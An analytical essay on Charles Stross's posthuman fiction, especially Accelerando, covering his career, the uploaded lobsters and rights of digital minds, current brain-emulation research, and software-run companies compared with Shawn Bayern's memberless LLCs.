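# Charles Stross's fiction of posthuman economic succession: Accelerando, the Eschaton novels and the robot novels

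## Stross's novels and the ideas they start from

Charles Stross (b. 1964) is a British science fiction writer who lives in Edinburgh. Before he could live on his fiction, he worked as a pharmacist and a programmer and wrote a magazine column about Linux, the free operating system. The five novels covered here appeared between 2001 and 2013, one of them first as nine magazine stories. All five are about what happens to people once minds descended from human technology are more capable than humans. In *Accelerando* those minds take over the economy and then dismantle the planets. In the two Eschaton novels a single artificial intelligence polices human history. The two robot novels take place after humanity has died out, among the machines it left behind.

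| Novel | Year | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| *Singularity Sky* | 2003 | Human colonies scattered among the stars, under the eye of an AI called the Eschaton |
| *Iron Sunrise* | 2004 | The Eschaton's universe again |
| *Accelerando* | 2005 (as stories, 2001–2004) | The solar system, from the early twenty-first century onwards |
| *Saturn's Children* | 2008 | Robot society after human extinction |
| *Neptune's Brood* | 2013 | The same robot society, long afterwards |

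These are three separate settings, and events in one do not affect the others. The Eschaton universe and the world of *Accelerando* are easy to confuse because both grew out of the same idea and reached readers in the same years. Penguin Random House adds to the confusion by listing *Accelerando* on its website under a series called "Singularity". In *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, a public discussion hosted by Lebkowsky (2003) on the WELL, an early online community, Stross said that *Accelerando* had no connection with the Eschaton books. He did set *Glasshouse* (2006) in the *Accelerando* universe.

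The settings also have different physics. Stross allowed faster-than-light ships into the Eschaton novels because he wanted to write space opera and saw no way to do it without them. By the time he was planning *Neptune's Brood*, he had been influenced by "Mundane SF", a programme of the writer Geoff Ryman and his students, who complained that science fiction had come to rely lazily on stock devices nobody has evidence for. In *Charles Stross*, a Locus interview from before the book appeared, he said that a novel with faster-than-light starships is about as credible as one with dragons and magic swords. The people of *Neptune's Brood* are robots for the same reason, since humans do not adapt to other planets.

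When a reader on the WELL asked Stross how plausible his futures were, he answered "not very" for *Singularity Sky*. He thought *Accelerando* was "a bit more rigorous", since it starts close to the present, but he expected it to be obsolete by the time he finished it because science fiction writers reliably miss something enormous. Almost nobody in the 1970s predicted the personal computer. In 2003, Bruce Sterling's *Schismatrix*, which Stross ranks above William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, still read to him like cutting-edge work, but the word "nanotechnology" does not appear in it.

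### From a payments start-up to "Lobsters"

Stross sold his first story to the British magazine *Interzone* in 1986. He had studied pharmacy on the advice that a novelist needs a day job, and he qualified in 1987, but he had trouble sleeping when he suspected he might have poisoned somebody. He then took a one-year conversion degree in computer science, spent about four years as a technical writer, and moved into web work. He later joined Datacash, a Scottish start-up, as its first programmer two weeks before the company formally existed, and left two months after it floated on the stock market.

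Stross worked on card payments. Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009) includes an extract about this work. From late 1998 to the middle of 1999, a French bank's e-commerce subsidiary gave him the most trouble. Its servers would process a card transaction, but the acknowledgement might be lost if the poor leased line between London and Paris failed at that moment. If the exchange rate had changed in the meantime, a refund would not go through at the rate of the original sale. He wrote fiction at weekends to take his mind off the work.

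"Lobsters", the story that became the first chapter of *Accelerando*, came out of Stross's job as a programmer. He told the trade magazine Locus, in *Charles Stross* (2003), that he wrote it "as an alternative to having a nervous breakdown". Twenty years after the novel appeared, he told the news agency AFP that he had been trying to "bottle up all the future shock I was living with" while overworked and facing an exponential growth curve.

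Exactly when he wrote the story is less clear. The Locus interview suggests 1997. In the same year as that interview, he said on the WELL that he wrote it in 1998 or early 1999, and in May 2026, posting on the forum Hacker News as cstross, he said 1998. Two accounts therefore support the later date, which also better fits the worst of the Datacash period. In the 2026 post he also misremembered the story's publication date as 2002. It appeared in the June 2001 issue of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, according to the publication history printed in the novel.

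Stross's books came out in a different order from the one in which he conceived them. He drafted *Singularity Sky* in 1995 and 1996, earlier than any of these dates for "Lobsters". Around the middle of 1998 he sent it to the American publisher Tor, where it sat with an editor for about eighteen months. A small British press accepted it but closed down. Ace published it in 2003, by which time *Asimov's* had run six of the nine *Accelerando* stories. Meanwhile, in early 2000, Stross had given notice at Datacash to join an internet provider, but the dot-com bubble burst during his notice period and the new job disappeared before he could start. He lived on his Linux column and other journalism until his novels could replace that income.

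### The singularity and its vocabulary

SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* names Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity as the main influence on Stross's career. The singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans make the future unpredictable to humans. Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, set out the idea in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that human intelligence has set the pace of every invention so far, but that a smarter mind could take over the inventing and create a mind smarter still. Progress would then run at a speed set by the machines, and people would have no model for predicting it.

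Vinge thought people might reach the singularity by enhancing themselves, which he called intelligence amplification, as well as by building a computer that wakes up. Stross was interested in amplification in 2003 but saw a difficulty with it. He thought an amplifier works only within a particular domain, and that nobody can amplify intelligence in general without first finding out what it is. He told Lebkowsky's readers that Google and a laptop made him better at certain kinds of research but wouldn't help him use a lathe or a sewing machine.

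The singularity is a practical problem for novelists, because nobody can write convincing characters who are far cleverer than the author. Stross described it as a crack across the road for any writer of space opera. He called the Eschaton a tap-dance around the edge. The superhuman AI exists, but it has scattered humanity among the stars, and the stories follow the people. He intended *Accelerando* to be "the actual in-your-face novel about the singularity", with the characters living through it.

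Stross relied on a second borrowed idea to get them through. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described an operation in which a robot surgeon reads a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time. For each layer, the surgeon writes a program that reproduces its behaviour, lets the patient compare the program with the living tissue, and then removes the tissue. At the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. An upload is a mind run as software after its brain has been scanned, and the word also means the act of making one. Early in "Lobsters", in *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), researchers in San Diego do much the same to lobsters, one neuron at a time. Uploads matter to the plot because they are files, so a character can send a copy of herself to another star and also stay at home, and the two will then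 lead different lives.

If minds are software, they are limited by hardware. Computronium is matter rearranged to do as much computation as possible, and people usually credit the term to Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Taken to its conclusion, the idea implies converting every planet into computronium, and *Accelerando* ends up with a Matrioshka brain, nested shells of computers around the sun. Stross tracks progress toward this by the solar system's computing power per kilogram of its mass, in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a measure he called a clock. In the second chapter, each day's newborn babies and each day's new microprocessors add the same amount, 10²³ MIPS, and the microprocessors are about to start adding more.

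The figures are implausible. If thirty million chips a day share 10²³ MIPS, each chip runs at about 3 × 10¹⁵ MIPS, roughly a trillion times the speed of a desktop processor in 2001. The clock conveys direction and acceleration well enough, but it isn't reliable for dating events.

Posthumans and "weakly godlike" minds live in that hardware. A posthuman is a mind descended from humans or their technology that no longer thinks or lives as a human does. "Weakly godlike" is Stross's own phrase for minds far beyond human ability but still bound by physics. Those limits matter in his plots, because a weakly godlike mind can outthink everyone alive and yet must find energy and get rid of heat.

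Stross met many of these ideas among the Extropians, a mostly American movement of the late 1980s and 1990s that argued on an internet mailing list and wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. He described its members to AFP as "some interesting and very odd people" who were keen on self-improving AI, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and space colonisation, and had a strong libertarian bent. In 2003 he called himself a fellow-traveller, with no quarrel with their goals, but he found some of their methods dubious and did not accept all of their ideas. He also became friends there with the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod.

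The list influenced Stross's fiction. In the first chapter of *Accelerando* the hero shakes hands with an investor in "extropian" ventures whom he has known for nearly a decade, but only through a closed mailing list. One reader on the WELL enjoyed *Singularity Sky* as a parody of the extropian movement. Stross believes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil "strip-mined" the list for his bestsellers on the singularity, though AFP offers no evidence for this beyond his word. Stross also borrowed from Kurzweil, and admits he stole the clock in *Accelerando* from him.

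### Three generations in *Accelerando*

Stross meant "Lobsters" to stand alone, but it seemed to need a sequel. In a second interview, Locus' *Charles Stross* (2005), he recalled that halfway through writing that sequel he had the "insane idea" of a trilogy of trilogies covering three generations of a family. The project took him five years. *Asimov's* printed the last story in December 2004, and Ace published the book, *Accelerando*, on 5 July 2005, with about a tenth of the text changed and a couple of serious plot inconsistencies removed.

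In "Lobsters", "Troubadour" and "Tourist", Manfred Macx roams Europe early in the century, giving away ideas that make other people rich and living on what they give him in thanks. He finds work in space for a group of uploaded lobsters that want to get away from humans. He marries and then divorces Pamela, who recruits for the American tax authorities, and he keeps a robot cat, Aineko, that grows steadily more intelligent.

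Their daughter Amber ("Halo", "Router", "Nightfall") escapes Pamela through a legal trick that makes her the slave of a shell company, travels to Jupiter and founds a tiny state of her own. An uploaded copy of her then leaves with a crew of other uploads in a starship the size of a drinks can. They find an alien communications router orbiting a brown dwarf three light years away, and beyond it the remains of a civilisation whose companies still exist although its builders have vanished.

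The chapters "Curator", "Elector" and "Survivor" follow Sirhan, the son of the Amber who stayed behind. When the travellers return, posthumans are turning the inner planets into computronium and running an economy in which no unmodified human can take part. The humans live in cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere. Amber campaigns for leaving the solar system, loses the election, and escapes with help from the lobsters. In the last chapter the refugees have settled around the brown dwarf, and Aineko, now far more intelligent than any of them, returns with a proposal for Manfred.

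*Accelerando* won the Locus Award for best science fiction novel. *Accelerando*, *Singularity Sky* and *Saturn's Children* were all Hugo finalists, but Stross's three Hugo wins were for novellas set in other fictional worlds. Danaylov (2011), in *Charlie Stross*, said *Accelerando* was part of the reason he started a blog and podcast about the singularity.

In a 2026 post, Stross denied that *Accelerando* is optimistic about technology or in favour of AI. He wrote that by the last page the human species is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories in something "arguably not alive". This is partly an interpretation, since Manfred and his family are still there in the last chapter, and whether they count as survivors depends on whether a restored copy of a person is that person.

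It is also slightly at odds with what he had said earlier. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, Stross (2012) described *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comedy he had written with Doctorow, as testing to destruction ideas he had handled "rather less critically" in *Accelerando*. I think both remarks can be true. The outcome in *Accelerando* is bleak for humans, but the book takes for granted that uploading works, that software can be a person and that computing power keeps climbing, and the bleak outcome depends on those assumptions.

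## The uploaded lobsters and the first rights of digital minds

The first uploads in *Accelerando* are California spiny lobsters, *Panulirus interruptus*. The researchers who scan them start with the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach. The laboratory belongs to Jim Bezier, a rich man with an untreatable brain tumour, and Manfred Macx infers that the tumour is why Bezier is interested in uploading. On Bezier's computers the lobsters absorb an expert system (a program that reasons from coded knowledge), become self-aware and break into the website of the Moscow Windows NT User Group.

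Manfred knows none of this when a courier in Amsterdam hands him a disposable phone. The caller has a thick Russian accent, claims to be the former KGB and wants to defect. It learned English from *Sesame Street* and *Teletubbies* and fears being sued over what it learned. It points out that humans need not worry that a cereal company will repossess their intestines for digesting unlicensed food. Manfred assumes the caller is a leftover Cold War chatbot and suggests that it post a copy of itself on a file-sharing network, where nobody could delete it. "Am not open source!" it answers. "Not want lose autonomy!" Manfred ends the conversation by throwing the phone into a canal.

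The refusal is a good joke about software licences, and it is also correct. If anyone may copy the lobsters, anyone may edit a copy, put it to work or torment it. Neither a proprietary licence nor a free one gives a program any say over itself.

When the lobsters call again, they explain what they are and ask Manfred to take them to "the ocean", far from humans and from the coming singularity. Stross describes them as dim-witted and huddling, and poorly equipped for an internet full of advertisements featuring small edible animals. Manfred reflects that he too will one day be a living fossil among minds he cannot understand, and decides that the Golden Rule obliges him to help.

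Manfred finds the lobsters a job running a self-replicating factory that Bob Franklin, an investor in "extropian" ventures, wants to build on a comet. Once the comet is more than a couple of light-minutes away, the signal delay makes it impossible to run the factory from Earth. A human crew would cost too much for a fifty-year trip, and Franklin doubts that his people can write a good enough AI within the decade. In return for the lobsters, Manfred wants time on the deep-space tracking network. He plans to beam a copy of them, a couple of gigabytes in size, towards what look like alien computers in the Andromeda galaxy, so that they have a backup nobody on Earth controls.

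Franklin first wants to buy the intellectual property from Bezier. Manfred gives away nearly everything he invents, but he uses a patent to block the purchase. That morning he patented the use of lobster-derived autopilots in spacecraft and signed the patent over to a foundation, so Franklin must give the lobsters an employment contract or do without them.

### The argument from precedent

Franklin protests that the lobsters are just software, a ten-million-neuron network attached to a syntax engine and a poor knowledge base, and he isn't sure it is sentient. "That's what they'll say about you, Bob," Manfred replies. He expects companies to be uploading humans in a couple of years, and he knows of six others in the business, none of them thinking about the legal status of the people they will make. Manfred argues that what Franklin does now will shape how others treat him when his own body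 fails.

Manfred believes the lobsters are conscious, but his argument does not depend on it. Under pressure he falls back on a weaker claim, that if nobody treats the lobsters as people, later uploads might not be treated as people either. This appeals to Franklin's self-interest, and Franklin can accept it even if he still thinks the lobsters are just animals.

But a private contract binds only its parties, so a court or parliament would still have to adopt the principle. A court could also protect uploaded humans but not uploaded lobsters, on the ground that only the humans were legal persons before they were uploaded. Manfred's precedent matters only if the lobsters would lose their case because they are software, since a loss because they are crustaceans would not threaten Franklin.

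Manfred is also selective about which digital minds he defends. In the second chapter he haggles over a talking suitcase with "a keen sense of loyalty", buys it and leaves what Stross calls a slave market with his new luggage rolling behind him. His reason for defending the lobsters, that people may one day be uploaded too, doesn't extend to a suitcase.

Pamela, Manfred's fiancée, has come to Europe to settle Bezier's taxes. Bezier has moved on to cats, and he hopes to pay part of his bill by giving the Pentagon uploaded kittens to steer smart bombs, with the targets disguised as mice. Manfred asks Pamela how she would like to wake up a thousand times inside a bomb, only to die again. She replies that the kittens are software that could be restarted on another machine, so destroying one isn't killing it. She adds that thirty million dollars in tax would pay for lifetime nursing-home care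 for a hundred pensioners.

Her first answer is weak, because restarting a kitten does not undo what it felt as it fell, and the Pentagon would restart it only to fly it into another target. Pamela's second answer is that people who already exist and are in need should come first. This is harder to dismiss, because it holds even if uploads are fully conscious, and Manfred never says why those people shouldn't come first. At the end of the chapter she leaves a box containing an uploaded kitten outside his hotel room, like the boxes an unknown sender has been mailing him.

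### One person, one vote

By the third chapter, about eight years later, the lobsters have a colony on a comet and Manfred works for Gianni Vittoria, an Italian politician. Gianni wants to pass an Equal Rights Amendment that would let every sapient being vote, own property and upload. He traces the campaign back to Manfred's "crustacean rights" and asks where everyone will be in fifty years if copyright, rather than civil rights, covers uploads. Manfred's partner Annette pictures a world where people become property when they die.

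Opposition comes from what is left of Bob Franklin, who died of a brain tumour and left a partial recording of his mind. His followers in the Franklin Collective take turns running it in their own heads. "One person, one vote, is obsolete," says Alan, one of the followers. He asks whether each warm body or each sapient individual should get a vote, and what to do about a mind spread over several bodies. This last question is practical for the Collective, since Franklin can speak through Alan and another follower, Monica, in the same conversation.

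Copying makes the problem worse. If every running copy has a vote, a rich upload can make a million copies of herself the night before an election and delete them the next morning, so each extra vote costs only as much as the hardware to run a copy. If only the original has a vote, two copies who have lived apart for decades, like the two Ambers later in the novel, must share it. A waiting period before new copies could vote would stop the overnight fraud, but a party with a data centre could make its copies earlier. People can already create new voters by having children, but children take eighteen years to reach voting age and often disagree with their parents.

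The legal status of deletion is no clearer. Manfred asks the Collective how the law should account for Franklin when they stop running him. He compares Franklin to people who paid to have their heads frozen, who had no civil rights because the law did not recognise death as reversible. A paused upload is in the same position. It is not dead, since someone could resume it, but it cannot object to anything, and its host can pause it by not paying for electricity. A copyright holder would have even more power, including the right to copy the upload and sell the copies. Stross later explored that kind of ownership with robots in *Saturn's Children*.

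Manfred proposes a new legal concept of a person that would cover restored uploads, sentient corporations (ordinary companies can already own property and sue) and people who leave group minds. Gianni instead offers Franklin the right to direct his own company again, as if he were still alive, in exchange for the Collective's support, but neither man tells Alan how to count the votes.

The precedent does help humans, though not through the courts. In Amsterdam, Manfred helped the lobsters because he expected to be in their position one day. By the eighth chapter his family is in that position, and the lobsters, now a power in their own right, help them escape.

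### What thirty neurons do

The stomatogastric ganglion is real, but it is an unlikely source of a mind. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, it has 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, and produces two rhythms that move two regions of the stomach. The fast rhythm repeats about once a second and the slow one every five to fifteen seconds. Stross seems to have known that the ganglion controls the stomach, because his lobsters recall waking from the "noise of billion chewing stomachs".

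The neuroscientist Eve Marder, of Brandeis University, became known for her work on this ganglion. In the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen were studying three types of neuron in *Panulirus interruptus*, the species in the novel. As Marder recalls in *Understanding Brains*, they realised "to our horror" that nine different circuits would fit their recordings. Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, had created parallel routes for the signal. They found the right circuit by using light to inactivate neurons, singly or in pairs.

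Even a correct wiring diagram would not be enough to predict the ganglion's output, because the same thirty cells with the same connections can produce different rhythms. According to *Women in Neuroscience*, neuroscientists widely assumed that a circuit's connections fix its output until Marder showed that neuromodulators could change the ganglion's activity. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that alter how neurons and synapses behave. The review *Dopamine* reports that dopamine alone affects the electrical properties of the cells in the fast circuit, the strength of their synapses and even the place on the nerve fibre where a spike begins.

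This disappointed biologists, who in the mid-twentieth century had hoped to explain simple nervous systems by combining a map of the connections with electrical measurements. The introduction to *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide*, a paper on roundworms, cites the crustacean ganglion as a particularly well-described example of why that was not enough. But Marder herself still calls a connectivity diagram "absolutely necessary".

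Manfred's account of the lobsters' uploading, which he calls "the Moravec operation", does not address this difficulty. Each simulated neuron would have to match the living one under every mixture of modulators the animal might produce, and testing a neuron in one chemical state reveals little about how it behaves in others.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

The best recent survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. An upload in Stross's sense has to be an emulation.

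Emulating a brain takes both a map of it and recordings of its activity, and their figures show how much progress has been made on each.

| Animal | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete nervous systems | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brains imaged, reconstruction under way | About 80% of the brain |
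| Adult fruit fly | Complete brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Small local samples from patients |

The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The data for a whole mouse brain would still fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Recording brain activity is harder than mapping because researchers must do it while the brain is alive and working, whereas they can take their time slicing dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of large brains to arrive without matching recordings, and nobody yet knows how to infer a brain's activity reliably from its structure.

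A fly's wiring map can guide a simulated body without any training. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 simulated neurons built from one female fly's wiring, with settings taken from an earlier model by Philip Shiu and colleagues. The network controlled a simulated body in arenas with sources of odour behind walls, and the fly reached 95% of the sources. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections but changing its partners. It reached 2% when they ignored the network's output and replayed the original leg movements from a rotated starting position. The fly's success therefore depended on both its particular wiring and feedback from its senses.

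The result is narrower than it sounds, because a hand-written rule uses the difference in odour between left and right to calculate which way the fly should turn. The network determines only how attractive or repellent the odour is. Some circuits also fail. The neuron that triggers the escape jump cannot drive its muscle, because the living fly relies on an electrical synapse there and the map records only chemical ones. About 68% of the cells that encode odours for memory fire in response to any given smell, against 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. The model also has no neuromodulation. The map covers more than 170,000 cells but still lacks electrical synapses and modulators, both of which complicated Marder's work on thirty cells.

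On this evidence, Manfred's couple of gigabytes is roughly enough to store the lobster's wiring, but not its chemistry as well. The fly network has about 68 connections per neuron. At the same density, Franklin's ten million neurons would have 680 million connections, which would take up about 2.7 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Some people think the first upload has already happened. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a video in March 2026 of a virtual fly run by a model of a fly's brain, and that its founder, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal". Eon had combined existing models of a fly's brain and body. Neuroscientists asked how the brain controlled the legs without a modelled nerve cord, and according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. Carboncopies,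 a group that works on brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success.

The most memorable reply, *The digital sphinx*, came from the University of Washington. It connected the wiring of a roundworm, an animal with 302 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly body through a network trained to produce walking, and the body walked. One eLife reviewer called this a clear proof that matching a trained network's outputs does not mean emulating what happens inside. Another wanted the team to shuffle the worm's wiring to see whether that made any difference, the kind of control that Minnick and colleagues later ran on the fly. Eon's fly deserves credit as a demonstration, but a walking body is far from enough to show that a fly has been uploaded.

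The experts surveyed about their forecasts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that whole brain emulations, if they ever arrive, will probably come in the distant future, after artificial general intelligence, or both. In *Accelerando*, emulations come first, and Franklin hires uploaded lobsters because copying an animal is easier than programming an AI. In reality, engineers have built capable AI systems, but nobody can yet copy a worm.

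### Moral status without an original

The change of order weakens Manfred's argument. Franklin could expect to become an upload, and Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) still appeals to that hope by promising that a successful upload "should feel like you". But nobody expects to become a language model, so anyone who wants moral status for AI systems has to argue from what the systems are like, above all from whether they experience anything.

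Andregg urged caution about his uploaded fly. "We don't know what its experience is - nobody does," he said, adding that Eon takes the possibility seriously. He has an upload to promote, but the reasoning does not depend on his motives. Uncertainty about whether a system can suffer is a reason to treat it decently when doing so takes little effort.

The best reason for doubt comes from an example in a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, who use it for a different purpose because they don't cover consciousness. A language model trained on a person's diary will write in that person's voice, and if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. The model could also plead for its life, but that would be evidence about the text it learned from rather than about whether it was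 afraid.

Manfred faces this problem when a voice on the phone asks for help in broken English. He reasonably assumes that it is a chatbot, but changes his mind on the second call, after looking up the caller and hearing that somebody copied it from living lobsters. That history, which a language model lacks, is better evidence than the plea, although Marder's work suggests that a copy made from wiring could lose much of the animal.

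Granting moral status too generously is also risky if that status includes a vote, because whoever owns the most hardware can create the most voters. Protection from cruelty does not carry this risk. The lobsters' original bargain is easier to defend than the amendment that followed it, because it gave them paid work, a backup and somewhere to live away from people without changing who could vote.

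## Companies that run as software

Manfred got the lobsters a contract, but he never got a court to recognize them as persons. In *Accelerando*, software can also do business by running a company. Companies are already legal persons, able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, so nobody has to settle first whether the software is conscious.

The first sign of such companies in Accelerando is a news summary in the opening chapter, which reports that the pieces of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap ownership so fast that the company named in a tax demand no longer exists by the time the demand arrives, even though the same staff are still writing the same software in the same offices in Mumbai.

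### Manfred's network

In "Troubadour", set three years later, a New Jersey lawyer called Glashwiecz wakes Manfred to ask whether he is a director of agalmic.holdings.root.184.97.AB5. Manfred has never heard of it, but he looks it up and finds he is a technical contractor reporting to its president. The president, secretary and chair are all companies themselves, and each owns a third of the shares. The company's regulations are written in Python, a programming language.

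More than sixteen thousand companies follow this pattern. Each has three directors and is itself a director of three others, so the companies can fill every seat without a human. Each runs a script that takes instructions from its directors and passes instructions on. Stross compares them to the cells in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Together the companies calculate how to allocate resources, which Soviet planners once tried to do by hand. Manfred hopes to sell the network as a planned economy that can trade with the markets around it.

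A human, Manfred, is still behind the companies. His software files their accounts and votes in their directors, and their names describe a tree with a root that somebody can own. A lawyer could identify him by finding the root, though tracing the officers of one company would only lead in circles.

Glashwiecz, who represents Pamela in the divorce, floods the network with lawsuits instead. Within twenty-two hours half the companies have been sued, and a new suit is arriving every sixteen seconds. Some allege age discrimination by companies that have no employees. Another alleges that a company is using orbital lasers to make a chihuahua bark. An intern at the law firm took the idea from denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with requests. Manfred thinks a week of this would saturate every court in the United States. That seems too pessimistic, since the rate is about 38,000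 suits a week and American state courts take in millions of civil cases a year. The suits are a bigger problem for the defendant, who has to answer each one even though generating it takes almost no effort.

Manfred doesn't build a machine to answer them. He gets out of the business in five moves:

1. He sells a controlling interest in the root company to Athene Accelerants, a venture capital firm in Maastricht.
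2. Athene belongs to a shell company, which belongs to the pension trust of the Italian Communist Party. Anyone who sues the network is now meddling in the finances of an Italian party of government.
3. He assigns the rights to a hoard of twentieth-century music to the network, which has grown to 1,048,575 companies. Each company holds the rights to a given song for about fifty milliseconds and then passes them on.
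4. He signs over his share of the profits to Pamela. At the value the copyright enforcers put on the music, she has received more than a billion dollars.
5. He uploads the music to anonymous file-sharing networks and sets the companies to grant every copyright request for free.

Pamela therefore owns a share of profits that will probably never exist, and the gangsters who bought the record industry now have a claim against her instead of Manfred. The number of companies looks like a programmer's joke, because it is one less than 2^20.

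The fifty-millisecond transfers are the cleverest part of the scheme but probably the least useful. A judge who couldn't tell which company held a song could order whoever ran the network to stop moving it. An American court had already frozen Manfred's assets before the sale, and courts can undo transfers made to cheat a spouse. He is relying instead on being in Paris with a political party on his side, and he admits he may not be able to return to the United States.

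### Why gratitude gives way

Until the divorce, Manfred lives by what he calls agalmic exchange, an economy of things that are not scarce, such as ideas, which he can give away and still have. In Amsterdam, a consumer protection group pays for his hotel suite, six airlines let him fly as if he worked for them, and a shop refuses his money because he once testified in a free-speech case. His wealth is his reputation, which trades publicly like a share and stands about thirty points above IBM's. The American tax authorities assume he is a racketeer. Pamela tells him he would owe roughly $12.4 million in income tax if he came home and started a company.

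Manfred can't pay for his divorce settlement with gratitude. He needs money, so he holds on to intellectual property he had meant to release. He has also patented his own genome, and he threatens to sue Pamela over it if she takes him to court for neglecting their daughter. When she asks what became of the communist who shared information freely, he answers, "Divorce happened." His reputation also falls twenty points in two hours as confidence falls across the whole market in reputations, although he can find nothing he has done wrong.

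Gianni Vittoria, the politician who later campaigns for the rights of uploads, doubts the planned economy for a different reason. He is glad that the companies need no people, but he thinks they must not direct people, because that would enslave humans to an abstract machine. Manfred replies that the market is an abstract machine too, and a lousy one. He expects humans to be obsolete as economic units within a couple of decades and wants to make everyone rich before then.

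That forecast also threatens agalmic exchange, though Manfred doesn't draw the conclusion. A person who makes a fortune from a free idea may feel obliged to pay for the giver's hotel room, but a company running a script can use the idea without feeling any obligation. The early chapters show finance absorbing the gift economy rather than companies defeating it. By the fifth chapter, Amber is rich partly because of "goodwill futures" based on her father's reputation, and the money is paying for a starship. In the novel's later chapters, posthumans trade through a system called Economics 2.0, in which unmodified humans cannot take part at all.

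### How Amber becomes her own property

Manfred's second use of the device is more personal. Amber wants to get away from Pamela, who has custody of her and an injunction against Manfred. The injunction doesn't cover Annette, so she sends Amber a company in a parcel. It works like this:

1. Amber sells herself as a slave to a limited company in Yemen, where slavery is legal in the novel. The company becomes responsible for her upkeep and her actions, and its property right displaces Pamela's parental rights.
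2. A trust fund controls the company through a network of other companies.
3. Amber is the trust's main beneficiary. When she comes of age she will control the whole network and can cancel her own slavery.
4. Until then, the shell company takes its orders from Amber. Her owner can tell her what to do, but only what she has told it to tell her.

The real Yemen abolished slavery in the 1960s, and most courts would hold that a child cannot sign such a contract. Pamela instead challenges it by converting to Shia Islam, which lets her claim that Amber is now a Muslim too. Under Yemeni law in the novel, it is doubtful whether Muslims can be enslaved, and the local imam is responsible for Amber's welfare. The imam is Sadeq Khurasani, an engineer and junior judge who lives alone in a small spacecraft near Jupiter.

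Amber can see three ways out, and they all favour her mother, Pamela. If she renounces Islam, the slave contract ends and Pamela gets her back. If she argues that the contract was void because she signed it in the United States, Pamela also gets her back. If she accepts the imam's authority, Pamela chooses her chaperone.

Amber escapes by acquiring a jurisdiction of her own. She uses borrowed equipment to build a habitat on a small rock orbiting Jupiter and makes herself its queen. Sadeq eventually finds against Pamela because "her motive is polluted", but he announces the ruling in Amber's throne room, where he would have struggled to enforce one against Amber. When a later wave of nuisance suits threatens to overwhelm her, Amber revives eleventh-century Scots law, with trial by combat as an option.

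### A real company with nobody in it

The closest real counterpart to this is the work of Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. His method uses the American limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write almost any rules into its operating agreement. Somebody forms an LLC as its only member and writes an agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program determines. The founder gives the company the program and some money, then resigns, leaving it with no members. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) argues that bitcoin makes this practical, because software can hold and spend it without a bank or an account in anyone's name.

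The legal argument is that an enforceable agreement can attach legal consequences to any identifiable state of affairs, including a program's output. If the agreement commits the company to buy whenever the program prints "buy", the printout is the company's decision. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, concluded that software could imitate many of the private rights of a legal person under existing law. In *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021), he points out that the technique works however intelligent the software is, so even a script that tosses a coin could be used.

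Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a reply based on Swiss law, describes the result as de facto legal personhood, in which the company owns the program that controls it. Amber's arrangement is almost exactly the same, and Stross later uses a similar one for the robots of *Saturn's Children*.

The founder's resignation is the weakest step. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law on which many states base their own, a company dissolves after ninety days without a member. An operating agreement may be able to override that rule, depending on how a court interprets it. Bayern (2019), writing on an Oxford law blog, questions how much difference having a member makes, since an LLC could have thousands of members who can act only unanimously, leaving none of them with practical control. Manfred's network avoids the problem in another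 way, because every company in it is owned by other companies.

Some critics expect judges to find a way to stop such companies whatever the statutes permit. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) considers three reasons judges might do so: the idea is too far outside legal experience, judges will fear a robot takeover, or the law exists to promote human rights. He rejects all three, though he accepts that a hundred lawyers would probably all deny that a robot can buy real estate. He also quotes a critic who thinks "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting his premises, but leaves that question for another time. Even if he reads the statutes correctly, his prediction may be wrong, because judges often consider the consequences when they interpret an unclear rule.

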